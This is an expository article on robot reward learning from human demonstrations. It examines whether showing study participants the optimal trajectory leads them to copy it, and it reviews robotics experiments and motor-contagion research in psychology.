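# How showing participants the optimal behaviour affects what they then demonstrate to a robot

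## Why experimenters assign an objective and show it

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot in which a person performs a task and the robot infers what to do from the performance. The person may steer the robot with a joystick, guide its arm by hand, or do the task themselves while cameras record. Researchers test these methods on volunteers, and they often begin by showing the volunteer the movement the robot should learn. A volunteer who has just watched that movement may simply repeat it. If so, the study measures how faithfully people copy, and the robot's apparent success depends partly on the example the experimenter chose.

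No published experiment appears to have established how often this happens. The direct test would be to show the ideal movement to only a random half of the participants and compare what the robot learns from each half. Without that test, the concern rests on indirect evidence, mainly research on human imitation and the mathematics by which a robot infers objectives from movements.

### From a movement to a reward

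A robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee over a table with a laptop on it. The cup's full path over time is a trajectory, written ξ, and a trajectory that a person produces to teach the robot is a demonstration. The simplest learner would store the demonstration and replay it, which works until somebody moves the laptop. In reward learning, the robot instead infers a reward function, a rule that scores trajectories, and then plans the trajectory that scores highest in the scene it faces. Researchers also call this inverse reinforcement learning when the robot learns from demonstrations. The robot can also learn from a correction, which is a push on the arm while it is moving. The practical benefit, as *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out, is that a robot that has learned from a person's pushes to stay close to one table will also stay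 close to a second.

The reward of a trajectory ξ is usually a weighted sum of its features, θ·Φ(ξ), found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The features Φ(ξ) are measurable properties of the trajectory, and the weights θ are numbers that set how much each feature matters. Real studies use few features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used four for a coffee-carrying arm: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to a person and how upright the cup is.

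This invented example uses two features, the cup's average height and its closeness to the laptop, both scaled from 0 to 1. Their weights are −0.6 and −0.8, so the person dislikes both height and closeness to the laptop, but dislikes closeness somewhat more. The arm can take only three trajectories, all of which pass over the laptop.

| Trajectory | Height | Closeness to laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
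| Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.70 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.64 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.78 |

The middle trajectory loses least, so it is the optimal trajectory under these weights. (In general several trajectories may tie for first place.)

Going from weights to the best trajectory is planning. The learner has to go the other way, and for that it needs an assumption about how people come to produce the trajectories they do. Nearly everyone in the field uses the same one. A person produces a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β·reward):

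P(ξ | θ) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories ξ′ that the person could have produced. Roboticists call this the Boltzmann model, and psychologists and economists, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, know it as the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Better trajectories are more likely, worse ones remain possible.

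The number β, which is zero or larger, sets how closely the person's behaviour follows the reward. At β = 0 the reward has no influence, and the person in the example picks each trajectory a third of the time. The person picks the best trajectory, the middle one, 56 per cent of the time at β = 10 and about 95 per cent at β = 50, and this share approaches 100 per cent as β grows without limit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models a person's inability to optimise the reward, not learning or exploration. Similarly, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes the person in the model as someone who intends the optimal trajectory but sometimes executes it badly.

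The robot can use this formula with Bayes' rule to infer a person's weights from their demonstrations. Under rival weights of −0.8 for height and −0.6 for the laptop, the low trajectory would be best. At β = 10, a person with these weights produces the middle trajectory only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent under the original weights. One demonstration of the middle trajectory therefore shifts the odds towards the original weights by a factor of 1.6, and three shift them by a factor of about 4. The factors multiply because the standard learning rule, which Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) set out in *I Know What You Meant*, treats a person's demonstrations as independent given the weights.

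The sum in the denominator matters too, because a demonstration is informative only when compared with what else the person could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey imagine a clumsy joystick user whose best effort still spills at least three quarters of the coffee. A robot that compares this effort with every trajectory the arm can make will conclude that the user wanted to spill.

### An objective nobody can observe

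Researchers can easily check whether a robot has inferred the right weights in simulation, because they wrote the demonstrator's weights into the program and can compare the robot's estimate with them. Merker and colleagues use simulated demonstrators of this kind, as does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which has a very similar coffee task. Human participants have their own preferences about cups and laptops, but nobody, including the participants, has written these down, so researchers have no known weights to compare with the robot's estimate.

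Recovering the participant's weights from a larger or cleaner set of demonstrations would be circular, because the robot's estimate also comes from demonstrations, through the model under test. It may also be impossible. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, to allow for people who attend to some features and neglect others, and in their formula a feature's weight appears only multiplied by its β. If a person paid no attention to the laptop, that β is close to zero and every possible laptop weight explains the demonstrations equally well. Someone who moves the cup past the laptop at widely varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy keeping the cup upright.

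Experimenters choose a reward function, called the assigned objective, and ask the participant to pursue it. They keep it from the robot and score the robot against it at the end. Losey and colleagues explain that they had no access to each person's internal preferences, so they defined the true θ themselves and conveyed it by demonstrating the optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues asked for preferences between pairs of short trajectories instead of demonstrations. They also taught participants about a reward function and hid it from the algorithm until the evaluation.

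Experimenters also assign an objective to make results comparable across participants. In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* (2019), 11 participants watched videos of a robot arm and judged its trajectories against reference trajectories that the experimenters supplied. According to the paper, personal preferences would have been more desirable, but novices may want movements that the arm cannot make, and the mix of answers would have differed from person to person. The experimenters also asked participants how far they agreed with the references.

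### Two scores, and whose weights they use

When researchers assign the objective, they mostly report one of two numbers. The first is the error in the weights, the distance ‖θ − θ̂‖ between the assigned weights θ and the robot's estimate θ̂. If the robot in the cup example estimates the rival weights, −0.8 and −0.6, each weight is off by 0.2, so the error is √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.28.

The second number is regret, the reward lost by following the robot's trajectory instead of the optimal one, with both scored by the assigned objective. The robot with the rival weights chooses the low trajectory, which is worth −0.70 under the assigned weights. The optimal trajectory, the middle one, is worth −0.64, so the robot's regret is 0.06.

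The error and the regret can disagree sharply. If the robot had estimated −1.2 and −1.6, double the assigned weights, the error would be 1.0, over three times as large, but the regret would be zero because doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. Some studies avoid this problem by holding the weights to a fixed length and reporting how closely the two sets align, for example by their dot product. That measure can make an estimate look better than it is. In the cup example, the rival weights have a dot product of 0.96 with the assigned ones, where 1 is perfect, yet the robot still takes the wrong path.

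Regret is closer to what a user would care about. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) defends it by arguing that the exact weights don't matter as long as they lead to similar optimal behaviour. It also rescales regret so that 0 means perfect and 1 means no better than acting at random. Rescaling makes it clear when a small regret is still a poor result. The low trajectory has a regret of only 0.06, but picking among the three trajectories at random would lose 0.067 on average, so its rescaled regret is 0.9.

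Both formulas use the experimenter's θ, and neither includes the participant's actual objective. If a participant ignores the instructions and demonstrates the low trajectory because they care only about keeping the cup low, a robot that infers their objective perfectly will get a poor score. The scores measure what they are supposed to measure only if the participant has adopted the assigned objective, so it matters a great deal how the experimenter communicates it.

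Experimenters can convey the assigned objective in several ways. They can show participants a trajectory that is optimal under the assigned weights and ask them to teach the robot to behave like that. They can also describe the objective in words, as Merker and colleagues did when they told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Knox and colleagues used points, giving each event in a delivery game a dollar value and telling participants to maximise the vehicle's earnings. Experimenters can also pay participants real money according to the assigned reward.

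Participants can understand a demonstration of an arm carrying a cup more easily than the instruction "weigh height at −0.6 and the laptop at −0.8". But they can't work out the exact weights from the trajectory. In the cup example, the middle trajectory is the best of the three whenever the laptop matters between 1 and 2.5 times as much as height, so even a participant who reasoned perfectly could only narrow the ratio to that range.

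The same holds for a still picture. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had 101 people teach a simulated robot to set a table, and gave them an image of the correct arrangement for each task so that they would know the true weights. The image shows where the fork, knife and cup belong, but not how much a misplaced fork matters compared with a misplaced cup, which the weights also encode.

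### Pursuing the objective or reproducing the path

Suppose the experimenter assigns the weights −0.6 and −0.8 and shows the middle trajectory, and the participant then demonstrates something very close to it. The participant may have understood that the cup should stay low and away from the laptop, and found that the middle trajectory balances the two best. Or the participant may be repeating the arm's path from memory without considering the laptop. One person may do some of both, so the question is how much people do of each after seeing an optimal trajectory.

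If the scene stays the same, the robot cannot tell from a demonstration whether the person is pursuing the objective or copying the trajectory they were shown. The experimenter chose that trajectory because it maximises θ·Φ(ξ) in that scene, so a person who does either well will produce the same movement. The Boltzmann model doesn't help distinguish them, because it explains a demonstration only by reward and noise and has no term for the influence of a trajectory the person has just watched.

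Copying therefore needs a stricter definition than resemblance, namely reproducing properties of the shown trajectory that the objective does not require. If the shown trajectory passes to the left of a vase, and passing to the right would earn the same reward, a participant who pursues the objective has no reason to favour the left.

Changing the scene can help distinguish participants who pursue the assigned objective from those who copy the shown trajectory. If the experimenter takes the laptop off the table, closeness to it is zero for every trajectory, so the low trajectory is now worth −0.06 and the middle one −0.24. A participant who pursues the assigned objective will drop to the low trajectory, while one who copies will stay in the middle and lose 0.18. However, a participant who took the shown trajectory to mean "carry the cup at about this height" would also stay in the middle.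 That participant is pursuing an objective in good faith, but not the one the experimenter assigned.

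## What published studies showed their participants

Participants who reproduce a trajectory they were shown may be following the experimenter's instructions, so judging a study requires knowing what they were told as well as what they watched. Losey and colleagues describe both in some detail for two experiments in which people corrected a robot arm by pushing it.

### Watching the wrong path and the right one

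In both experiments, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup using the wrong weights, and participants tried to correct it by pushing, pulling or twisting it while it moved. None of them had used this arm before.

Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, took part in one of the experiments. They spent half their trials with a robot that learned from pushes and half with a robot under impedance control, which gives way like a spring when pushed and then returns to its original path. Participants practised on a task in which the arm brought a cup too close to their body. In the three test tasks, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. Everyone attempted each task twice with each robot.

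Before each task, the experimenters showed participants the robot arm's original trajectory and the desired one. They told participants to correct the robot so that it achieved the desired behaviour, with as little interaction as possible. Losey and colleagues say they showed the trajectories so that participants would understand the assigned objective and get a sense of the corrections they would need to make. Giving participants a sense of the corrections does more than convey the objective, because it prepares them to make a particular movement.

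Participants learn more from seeing both paths than from seeing only the right one. The reward in these tasks had only two features, the length of the trajectory and one that changed with the task, such as the cup's height. A participant who watches the cup travel high and then low can tell that the height needs correcting. They also learn how low is low enough, solely from the trajectory the experimenters chose, whereas an instruction to keep the cup closer to the table would leave that open.

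Losey and colleagues also used the optimal trajectory in their scoring. They recorded how hard and how long participants pushed, as well as what they called the cost of the arm's movement. For simplicity, they calculated this cost from the one feature that needed changing in each task, as the absolute difference between its value and its value on the optimal trajectory. For example, if the feature is height and the optimal trajectory keeps the cup 10 centimetres above the table, an arm that carries the cup at 5 centimetres has the same cost as one that carries it at 15. The cost therefore measured how closely the movement matched the trajectory participants had just watched, but only on that feature. A participant who also reproduced an irrelevant bend in the path would have spent more effort without changing the cost.

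With the learning robot, participants used less force, pushed for less time and ended with a lower cost. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001 for each). Participants also rated it higher on seven-point scales for understanding them (5.1 against 1.7) and for collaboration (4.8 against 1.8), but found it no more predictable. One participant said that the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". However, the experimenters had decided what participants were supposed to care about, and the questionnaire asked whether the robot had understood "how I wanted it to do the task". Participants could agree with that whether they had adopted the objective or only wanted the arm back on the path they had been shown.

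The other experiment, with twelve people, dealt with accidental teaching. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may tilt it without meaning to, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push will infer that the person wanted it tilted. Losey and colleagues compared a rule that updates all the weights after each push with one that updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. The reward now had three features: the trajectory's length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's orientation. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in a harder one it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

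Before participants touched the arm in each task, the experimenters again showed them the robot's initial, incorrect trajectory and the desired one. They also told participants which learning rule the robot was using and that it took into account the cup's orientation and distance from the table. They deliberately gave no advice on how to teach, such as correcting one aspect at a time.

On the harder task, updating one weight at a time produced weights that lined up better with the assigned ones (p < 0.0001) and led to lower regret. When only the height was wrong, alignment did not differ significantly, and updating one weight at a time left the learned height further from the ideal. The one-at-a-time rule reduced the number of updates in the wrong direction on both tasks.

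The rule had less effect on the paths the arm actually took. Averaged over the two tasks, the regret of those paths did not differ significantly between the rules, although the rule's effect depended on the task. A participant would push until the arm was near the right path under either rule, whether they had a picture of that path in mind or were attending to height and tilt.

Losey and colleagues had also tested their method on simulated people, most of them path followers, who guided the arm back whenever it strayed too far from the desired trajectory. In the simplest simulation, the researchers also tried a simulated person who chose each action for its reward, as the robot's model assumes, and they report very similar results. That fits the difficulty of telling the two apart when the scene stays the same. It is a mild test, though, because the robot had a single weight to learn and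 the path followers' path was optimal under their own weights, whereas a participant who copies is following somebody else's path.

### Matching the path as the whole task

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, showed participants a trajectory and asked them only to match it. Participants moved sliders that set the weights of a reward function, looking for weights that would make the robot follow that trajectory. They never touched a robot or saw the reward function that had generated the trajectory.

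The experimenters recruited 30 people online for a version in which a robot crosses a grid of differently coloured squares, and 60 for a version in which a simulated arm moves near a table, a vase and a person. In the arm version, participants set four weights, one each for the arm's distance from the person's head, their torso, the vase and the table. They could then run the simulation to see the path their weights produced.

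Ratner and colleagues tested whether people tune weights better one layout at a time. Each participant tried two methods. In one, they looked for a single set of weights that worked in all the layouts. In the other, they tuned separate weights for each layout, and an algorithm combined them. The experimenters then measured regret in layouts not used for tuning (100 in the grid version). Averaged over the grid and arm versions, working one layout at a time took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret.

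Like Losey and colleagues, Ratner and colleagues showed the path because they needed a known reward to score against. But the algorithm that combined the weights did not model a person matching a path. It assumed that people choose weights θ̃ with probability proportional to

exp(β R(ξ*(θ̃); θ*)),

where ξ*(θ̃) is the best path under the chosen weights and R(·; θ*) is the hidden true reward. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to choices of weights instead of movements. Participants couldn't see the true reward, however. They could only judge a slider setting by how near its path came to the one on display, and two paths that look equally near can be worth quite different amounts.

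A follow-up experiment with 80 people shows how much the weights can vary when a participant matches the displayed path. For each layout, Ratner and colleagues worked out the feasible set, which is all the weights that would make the robot take that path. In the cup example, the set is every weight that makes the middle trajectory best, and a participant whose weight falls anywhere in that range has matched the path perfectly.

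Participants spent less time on layouts with large feasible sets, presumably because more slider settings work in them. The weights obtained from those layouts did worse in new ones. Regret was highest when the feasible sets were large and overlapped heavily across layouts, so that several layouts ruled out little more than one. It was lowest when both the sets and their overlap were small. The experimenters used only one group of five layouts for each of the four combinations of set size and overlap, so other features of those layouts may have contributed. Still, the direction of the effect makes sense, because matching a path reveals less about the reward behind it when the path is easier to match.

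### Explaining the priorities as well

In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) also assigned the reward, choosing it from a short list of candidates. They explained to participants which features took priority and demonstrated a trajectory that followed from this reward. They instructed participants to correct the robot so that it behaved as optimally as possible, while keeping physical effort to a minimum.

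The study examined whether a robot should interpret a person's pushes together or separately. In the in-person task, two robot arms carried a nearly full grocery bag towards the wrong container. Participants had to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but they could push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm towards the correct container therefore distorted the bag until the participant pushed the other arm to match. A robot that interprets the first push separately will infer that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

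Nine people each provided five rounds of corrections, and the robot had to identify the assigned weights among three candidates. It answered correctly 37 times out of 45 (82 per cent) when it considered the whole sequence of pushes, 24 times (53 per cent) when it considered only the final trajectory, and 14 times (31 per cent) when it treated each push separately. Guessing would average 15 correct answers.

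In the two-arm task, nobody could have reproduced the demonstrated trajectory exactly, so a participant's departures from it do not show that they were thinking about the objective. Someone trying to return both arms to the paths they had seen would also have pushed one arm and then the other.

Li and colleagues also had 15 people steer simulated robots in a web browser, using the arrow keys. With one robot, the final trajectory alone was about as informative about the reward as the full sequence of corrections. The researchers attributed this to people being able to bring one robot close to optimal behaviour. With two robots, the final trajectory was much less informative. The single-robot version is therefore the one in which a participant could have succeeded just by retracing the demonstrated path.

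Some recent studies that use language still show participants the optimal behaviour. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, participants typed their corrections and could replay both the goal trajectory and the robot's current one as often as they liked. Because they typed, they couldn't retrace the goal path by hand, but they could still describe the difference they saw between the two animations instead of stating what they wanted.

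### Two studies that report no showing

Jonnavittula and Losey asked ten students to teach a robot arm by joystick, and set three tasks that they were bound to fail to some degree. In one, they had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In another, they had to stack a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion. The third was the coffee task, with the controls linked so that the cup tilted as it moved across the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task.

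A standard learner learned to reproduce participants' failures, as in the example of the clumsy coffee carrier. Jonnavittula and Losey's method compares each demonstration only with alternatives that are similar or simpler, such as what the person would have produced with fewer or steadier joystick inputs. A demonstration that spills some coffee looks good next to alternatives that spill more, so the robot infers that the person wanted the cup upright. This method came closer to the true weights and had lower regret than both the standard learner and a method that compared demonstrations only with noisy variations.

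The paper describes the desired behaviour in each task but does not explain how participants learned of it. They may have watched it, heard it described, or already known that coffee should stay in the cup. The experimenters must have chosen a set of true weights to score against. If they showed participants the ideal motion, the joystick would have hidden most of the evidence of copying, because a failed attempt to retrace a path can look much the same as a failed attempt to keep a cup upright.

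Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, let participants decide part of the objective. Fifteen people, five for each task, taught a robot arm to carry a cup close to the table, to keep its distance from the person, or to scoop and pour. Participants marked the goal position at the start of each interaction and moved it within a marked region between interactions. The account of the study does not mention showing participants an optimal trajectory.

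Participants pointed to the goal themselves, so the experimenters knew where they wanted the arm to end up, which solves part of the measurement problem. The experimenters still set the rest of the objective, such as staying low, through the choice of task. Moving the goal also meant that participants could not use one memorised path for every interaction, although Mehta and Losey moved it to get more varied input, not to catch copying.

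The robot's final trajectory had lower regret under the study's method than under behaviour cloning, which imitates the demonstrated actions directly, when the task was to stay low or to pour. The study's method also led to lower regret than a method developed for Atari games when the task was to keep away from the person. Its advantage over a third method, which like the study's own learns a reward, was not statistically significant. With five people per task, the study could have detected only large differences.

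### Compliance and copying

The procedures differ enough that a single verdict on "showing the answer" would be misleading.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Scene | What they had to do | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losey and colleagues, learning against impedance control | 10 | Original and desired trajectories, before each task | Same as the task | Correct the arm to achieve the desired behaviour with little interaction | Force, pushing time, distance from the optimal trajectory on one feature |
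| Losey and colleagues, two learning rules | 12 | Original and desired trajectories, before each task | Same as the task | Correct the arm, in any way they liked | Alignment of weights, regret, feature differences |
| Ratner and colleagues, main studies | 30 (grid), 60 (arm) | Optimal trajectory under a hidden reward | Same for tuning, new for scoring | Find weights that produce the displayed trajectory | Time, regret |
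| Li and colleagues | 15 (browser), 9 (in person) | Desired trajectory, with priorities explained in words | Not specified for the showing | Make the robot behave as optimally as possible with little effort | Share of correct inferences |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | Demonstrate each task three to five times | Error in the weights, regret |
| Mehta and Losey | 15 | No showing reported | Goal moved between interactions | Teach the task with a goal they marked themselves | Regret |

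The shown arm might swing out to one side before it lowers the cup, though nothing in the objective calls for it. A participant who reproduces the swing is complying if the experimenter said "make the robot do this", but copying if the experimenter said "keep the cup low and away from the laptop", because the swing has nothing to do with that request. The movement and the data are identical in both cases. But the participant who complies has done what was asked, and any fault lies in treating the result as evidence of how well the robot learns what people want.

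Ratner and colleagues' studies are clearly instructed matching. The ten-person experiment by Losey and colleagues is too, on the most natural reading, because "this behaviour" in the instruction refers to the behaviour the experimenters had just demonstrated. However, a participant could take the phrase to mean the exact path or only the general manner of carrying the cup. The paper doesn't separately state the goal given to participants in the twelve-person experiment, but it refers to the trajectory the experimenters showed as the participants' own desired trajectory, which suggests that participants were meant to bring the arm to it.

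Li and colleagues asked participants for optimal behaviour and explained what that meant, so any match with the example they showed, beyond what the stated priorities required, would count as copying. Mehta and Losey also asked people to pursue an objective, but did not report showing them an example they could copy. Merker and colleagues asked for the same, stating their objectives in words and repeating them before each condition. Jonnavittula and Losey's study can't be classified without knowing how participants learned what to do.

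Losey and colleagues, in the ten-person experiment, and Li and colleagues, in theirs, asked participants to use minimal effort. Participants who follow this instruction should not copy incidental details of the shown trajectory, because doing so takes extra pushing. Because of this instruction, the existing data could also be checked for copying by looking for pushes that brought the arm closer to the shown trajectory without improving any feature included in the reward. Neither paper reports such an analysis. None of the five studies showed the optimal trajectory to some participants and withheld it from others.

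Of the five papers, only Ratner and colleagues' lists the showing as a limitation. In real reward design, they point out, people have to come up with the desired trajectory themselves. They supplied it so that participants would not differ in what they counted as completing the task. Their concern is realism, and they don't raise the possibility that participants reproduce features of an example that the objective never called for. (In a study where matching was the task, they had little reason to.)

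Losey and colleagues discuss unintended corrections at length, but by this they mean slips of the hand. The limitations they list concern the approximations in their method, the small number of intuitive features, and preferences about timing. Li and colleagues don't discuss the risk. Jonnavittula and Losey name only one limitation, which is that their method needs tuning for each environment.

Mehta and Losey come closest to addressing this problem, although they didn't show participants the optimal behaviour. Their method assumes that people's input is right on average, but they warn that it may have a persistent bias, as when a teacher can't reach across the table and every demonstration stops short of the goal. Copying would also be a persistent bias, because if every demonstration leans towards the same example, collecting more won't average out the error. They suggest that such a teacher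 could still compare two trajectories reliably, and that the robot could learn which type of input to trust. This may not work for copying, because a participant who has just watched the ideal path could also prefer whichever trajectory looks more like it.

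## How watching a movement changes the watcher's own movement

None of the robot studies above measured copying, but psychologists have measured a similar effect, called motor contagion, in which a person's movement shifts after they watch someone else's. *Visual background information modulates motor contagions in humans* (Saito, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the implicit effect of observing other people's actions on one's own. A participant could therefore sincerely pursue the assigned objective and still drift towards the shown trajectory without noticing.

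The most familiar evidence comes from a finger-lifting task. Participants lift their index finger when they see the number 1 and their middle finger when they see 2, while a hand on the screen lifts one of its fingers. They usually respond faster when the hand lifts the same finger they have to lift. *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?* (2026) notes that researchers have replicated this result several times, and *Validation of an online imitation-inhibition task* (2025) cites a meta-analysis. The task measures how soon people move, but a robot that learns from a demonstration depends on where the demonstrator's hand goes, so the relevant experiments are those that track the hand's path.

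### A higher arc than the task needs

Forbes and Hamilton (2017), in *Moving higher and higher*, asked 27 people to watch videos of a woman pointing to three of four red circles on a table. After each video, participants pointed to the same circles in the same order on their own table, while a sensor on the index finger recorded their movements. The instructions mentioned only the circles, so participants could take any path. Their table had no obstacles, so a low, flat movement would have been enough.

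The woman's finger rose to one of three heights between the circles. Forbes and Hamilton excluded three participants because too few of their trials could be divided into separate movements. The other 24 watched the videos in random order.

| Arc in the video | Actor's peak height (cm) | Participants' mean peak height (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2–3 | 3.82 | 1.42 |
| High | 8–9 | 4.96 | 2.10 |
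| Exaggerated | 14–15 | 5.40 | 2.80 |

From the low arc to the high arc, the actor's peak rose by about 6 cm and the participants' rose by 1.14 cm, or 19 per cent as much. When the actor's peak rose another 6 cm, the participants' rose by only 0.44 cm more, or 7 per cent as much. The response flattens as the actor's movement becomes more extreme, so no single percentage describes the effect.

Even the one-fifth figure is approximate. The actor's circles appeared 10.5 cm apart on the screen, while the participants' circles were 15 cm apart. If her heights were also measured as they appeared on the screen, a participant would have had to rise by 8.6 cm instead of 6 to reproduce the arc in proportion, and the share would fall to 13 per cent. There was also no condition without a model, so we can't tell whether the high arc made participants point higher than they otherwise would have or the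 low arc made them point lower.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Most participants moved higher after the high arc than after the low one, but fewer distinguished between the high and the exaggerated arcs, and a minority moved lower after the exaggerated one. The difference between those two conditions only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Some participants may have noticed the exaggeration and copied it deliberately. Forbes and Hamilton say they cannot tell motor contagion from overimitation (copying visibly unnecessary actions) and that both may have contributed, so their figures do not measure involuntary copying alone.

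They also wanted to know whether people would follow a movement that looked irrational. They analysed ratings by 79 people from a separate online sample, who judged how unnatural and inefficient each arc seemed and whether they would have moved differently. On a scale from 3 to 15, where higher means less rational, the low arc scored 9.04, the high arc 9.34 and the exaggerated arc 9.95. The exaggerated arc scored significantly worse than the high one, but by only 0.6 points. The raters seem to have found all three slightly odd, which is weak support for the idea that people follow movements they consider senseless.

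Hardwick and Edwards (2011), in *Observed reach trajectory influences executed reach kinematics in prehension*, found a much smaller effect. Their participants watched an experimenter grasp an object, sometimes with an exaggeratedly high reach, as though clearing an invisible obstacle. Forbes and Hamilton report that the experimenter's exaggerated reach was 7 cm higher than the normal one, and that participants raised their wrists about 3 mm higher after watching it, or 4 per cent of the difference they saw.

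The instructions may explain much of the gap. Hardwick and Edwards told participants to reach normally throughout, which gave them a reason to resist the influence, while Forbes and Hamilton did not specify a path. The tasks also differed: one involved grasping and the other pointing. A participant told to "keep the cup low" has an instruction about height, and so may be closer to Hardwick and Edwards's participants than to Forbes and Hamilton's.

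### Obstacles in somebody else's way

People also tend to move higher after seeing someone else move over an obstacle, even when nothing is in their own way, an effect called obstacle priming. Forbes and Hamilton tested it by adding a cup between the circles in some of the high and exaggerated videos, without changing the actor's movement. Participants' mean peak height rose from 5.18 to 5.50 cm (p = 0.006).

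The actor moved identically with and without the cup, so the height of her path cannot explain the extra 3 mm. Participants had apparently carried something about her surroundings into their own movements. But they don't seem to have worked out how much clearance the cup required, because a cup half the size had the same effect.

This effect makes it harder to test for copying by removing the laptop from the table. After watching a robot lift a cup over the laptop, someone who has fully adopted the assigned objective might still lift the cup slightly higher than necessary. A few millimetres of excess height would therefore be poor evidence of copying, but staying at the full height of the shown trajectory would be harder to attribute to this effect.

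Obstacle priming does not always appear. Griffiths and Tipper (2012), in *When far becomes near*, seated pairs of students at right angles to each other at a table. The students took turns reaching for a block and lifting it, and on half the turns an obstacle 18 cm high stood in the way. In one experiment, each student had their own board, block and obstacle. In the other, the pair shared a single set, which the experimenter slid across the table between turns. Each experiment had 16 participants, and the partner's reach was always 120 cm from the watcher's hand.

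The table gives the mean height of reaches with no obstacle present, in millimetres, according to what had happened on the preceding turns.

| Objects | No recent obstacle | Partner had just cleared one | Participant had cleared one on their own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | 200.40 | 201.21 | 206.58 |
| Shared set | 204.73 | 215.64 | 217.37 |

Watching the partner clear an obstacle raised the participant's next reach by 11 mm when the two shared a set, but made a difference of less than 1 mm when they had separate sets. Griffiths and Tipper suggest that people remember actions better when they involve objects they feel they own. A simpler explanation is that participants who shared a set watched the same obstacle slide towards them, and may have begun to plan a reach over it before the experimenter took it away.

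Forbes and Hamilton's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that priming strictly requires shared objects, since their obstacle existed only in a video. They point out that the two tables looked alike, and that their participants had to watch the actor to learn where to point, whereas Griffiths and Tipper's participants only watched. Both explanations suggest that robot-teaching studies could favour priming, because participants often watch the arm carry a cup over the table where they will be teaching, and they watch to learn what to teach.

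People may adjust their own movement to another person's without seeing that person move. In *Entrainment and task co-representation effects for discrete and continuous action sequences*, Van der Wel and Fu (2015) had participants move a wooden rod between two targets in time with a metronome, next to an assistant who did the same. On some trials the assistant had an obstacle between his targets. When there was a pause after each movement, participants moved higher if the assistant had an obstacle, and the effect was the same whether or not they could see him move. When the movement was continuous, the effect appeared only if they could see him.

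Van der Wel and Fu conclude that people making separate movements mentally represent their partner's task, while people moving continuously synchronise with the movement they see. Forbes and Hamilton's half-sized cup fits the first explanation badly, because a lower obstacle should call for a smaller adjustment. Still, if knowing about another person's obstacle is enough to make someone move higher, a participant who only hears that the robot must clear a vase could be affected too. Comparing that participant with one who watched the robot would show the added effect of seeing the path, but would miss any effect common to both.

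In *Dyadic movement synchronization while performing incongruent trajectories requires mutual adaptation* (2014), two people moved at the same time. One had to clear an obstacle, and the other's path also became slightly longer, even though it was unobstructed. Contagion could explain this, but the extra movement might instead have helped the pair stay synchronised.

### People also repeat themselves

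In both of Griffiths and Tipper's experiments, participants who had just reached over an obstacle themselves made their next unobstructed reach higher, by 6 mm with separate sets and 13 mm with a shared set. *Trajectory priming through obstacle avoidance in motor imagery* (Roberts, Wakefield and Owen, 2024) found the same kind of carry-over when people steered a cursor with a stylus. The 13 participants analysed took a higher path if they had just steered over an obstacle on the screen. Imagining the obstacle movement beforehand had no comparable effect. The usual explanation is that part of the plan for one movement persists into the next.

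When a study collects several demonstrations from each person, the standard learning rule treats them as independent. If watching the optimal trajectory shifts someone's first demonstration, and the first shifts the second, the robot will count the same influence more than once. None of these experiments tracked an influence across a series of demonstrations, so how long it would last is unknown.

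### When the model is a robot

The people in these experiments watched other people. Many of the arms used in robot-teaching studies have no head or torso, and they may not speed up and slow down as a human arm does. Both differences seem to weaken contagion.

The review *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (2016) describes experiments in which participants swung an arm in one direction while watching another agent move at right angles to it. Watching a person made their own movement less steady. An industrial robot arm had no such effect. A humanoid robot had a smaller effect than a person did, and it disappeared when experimenters hid the robot's body under a cloth. In *Moving Just Like You*, Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues (2012) likewise conclude that the effect depends on how closely the agent's way of moving resembles the observer's.

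*Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction* (Bisio, Sciutti and colleagues, 2014) came closer to robot teaching, because its participants watched first and moved afterwards. Thirteen people watched a woman and 14 watched iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. A curtain hid the demonstrator's face. The demonstrator moved a hand 20 cm, or carried a toy octopus to a container, at one of three speeds. Participants then did the same task, with no instruction about speed.

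Faster demonstrations led to faster responses, whether the demonstrator was the woman or the robot. Bisio and colleagues measured the influence as a slope, where 0 means participants ignored the demonstrator's speed and 1 means they matched it. For simple hand movements along a smooth path, the slope was 0.24 when iCub replayed a human pattern of acceleration. It fell to 0.06 when the robot accelerated briefly, held a nearly constant speed and then braked hard, and the effect of its speed was no longer significant. The robot's speed still influenced participants when it followed a jerky path with human timing.

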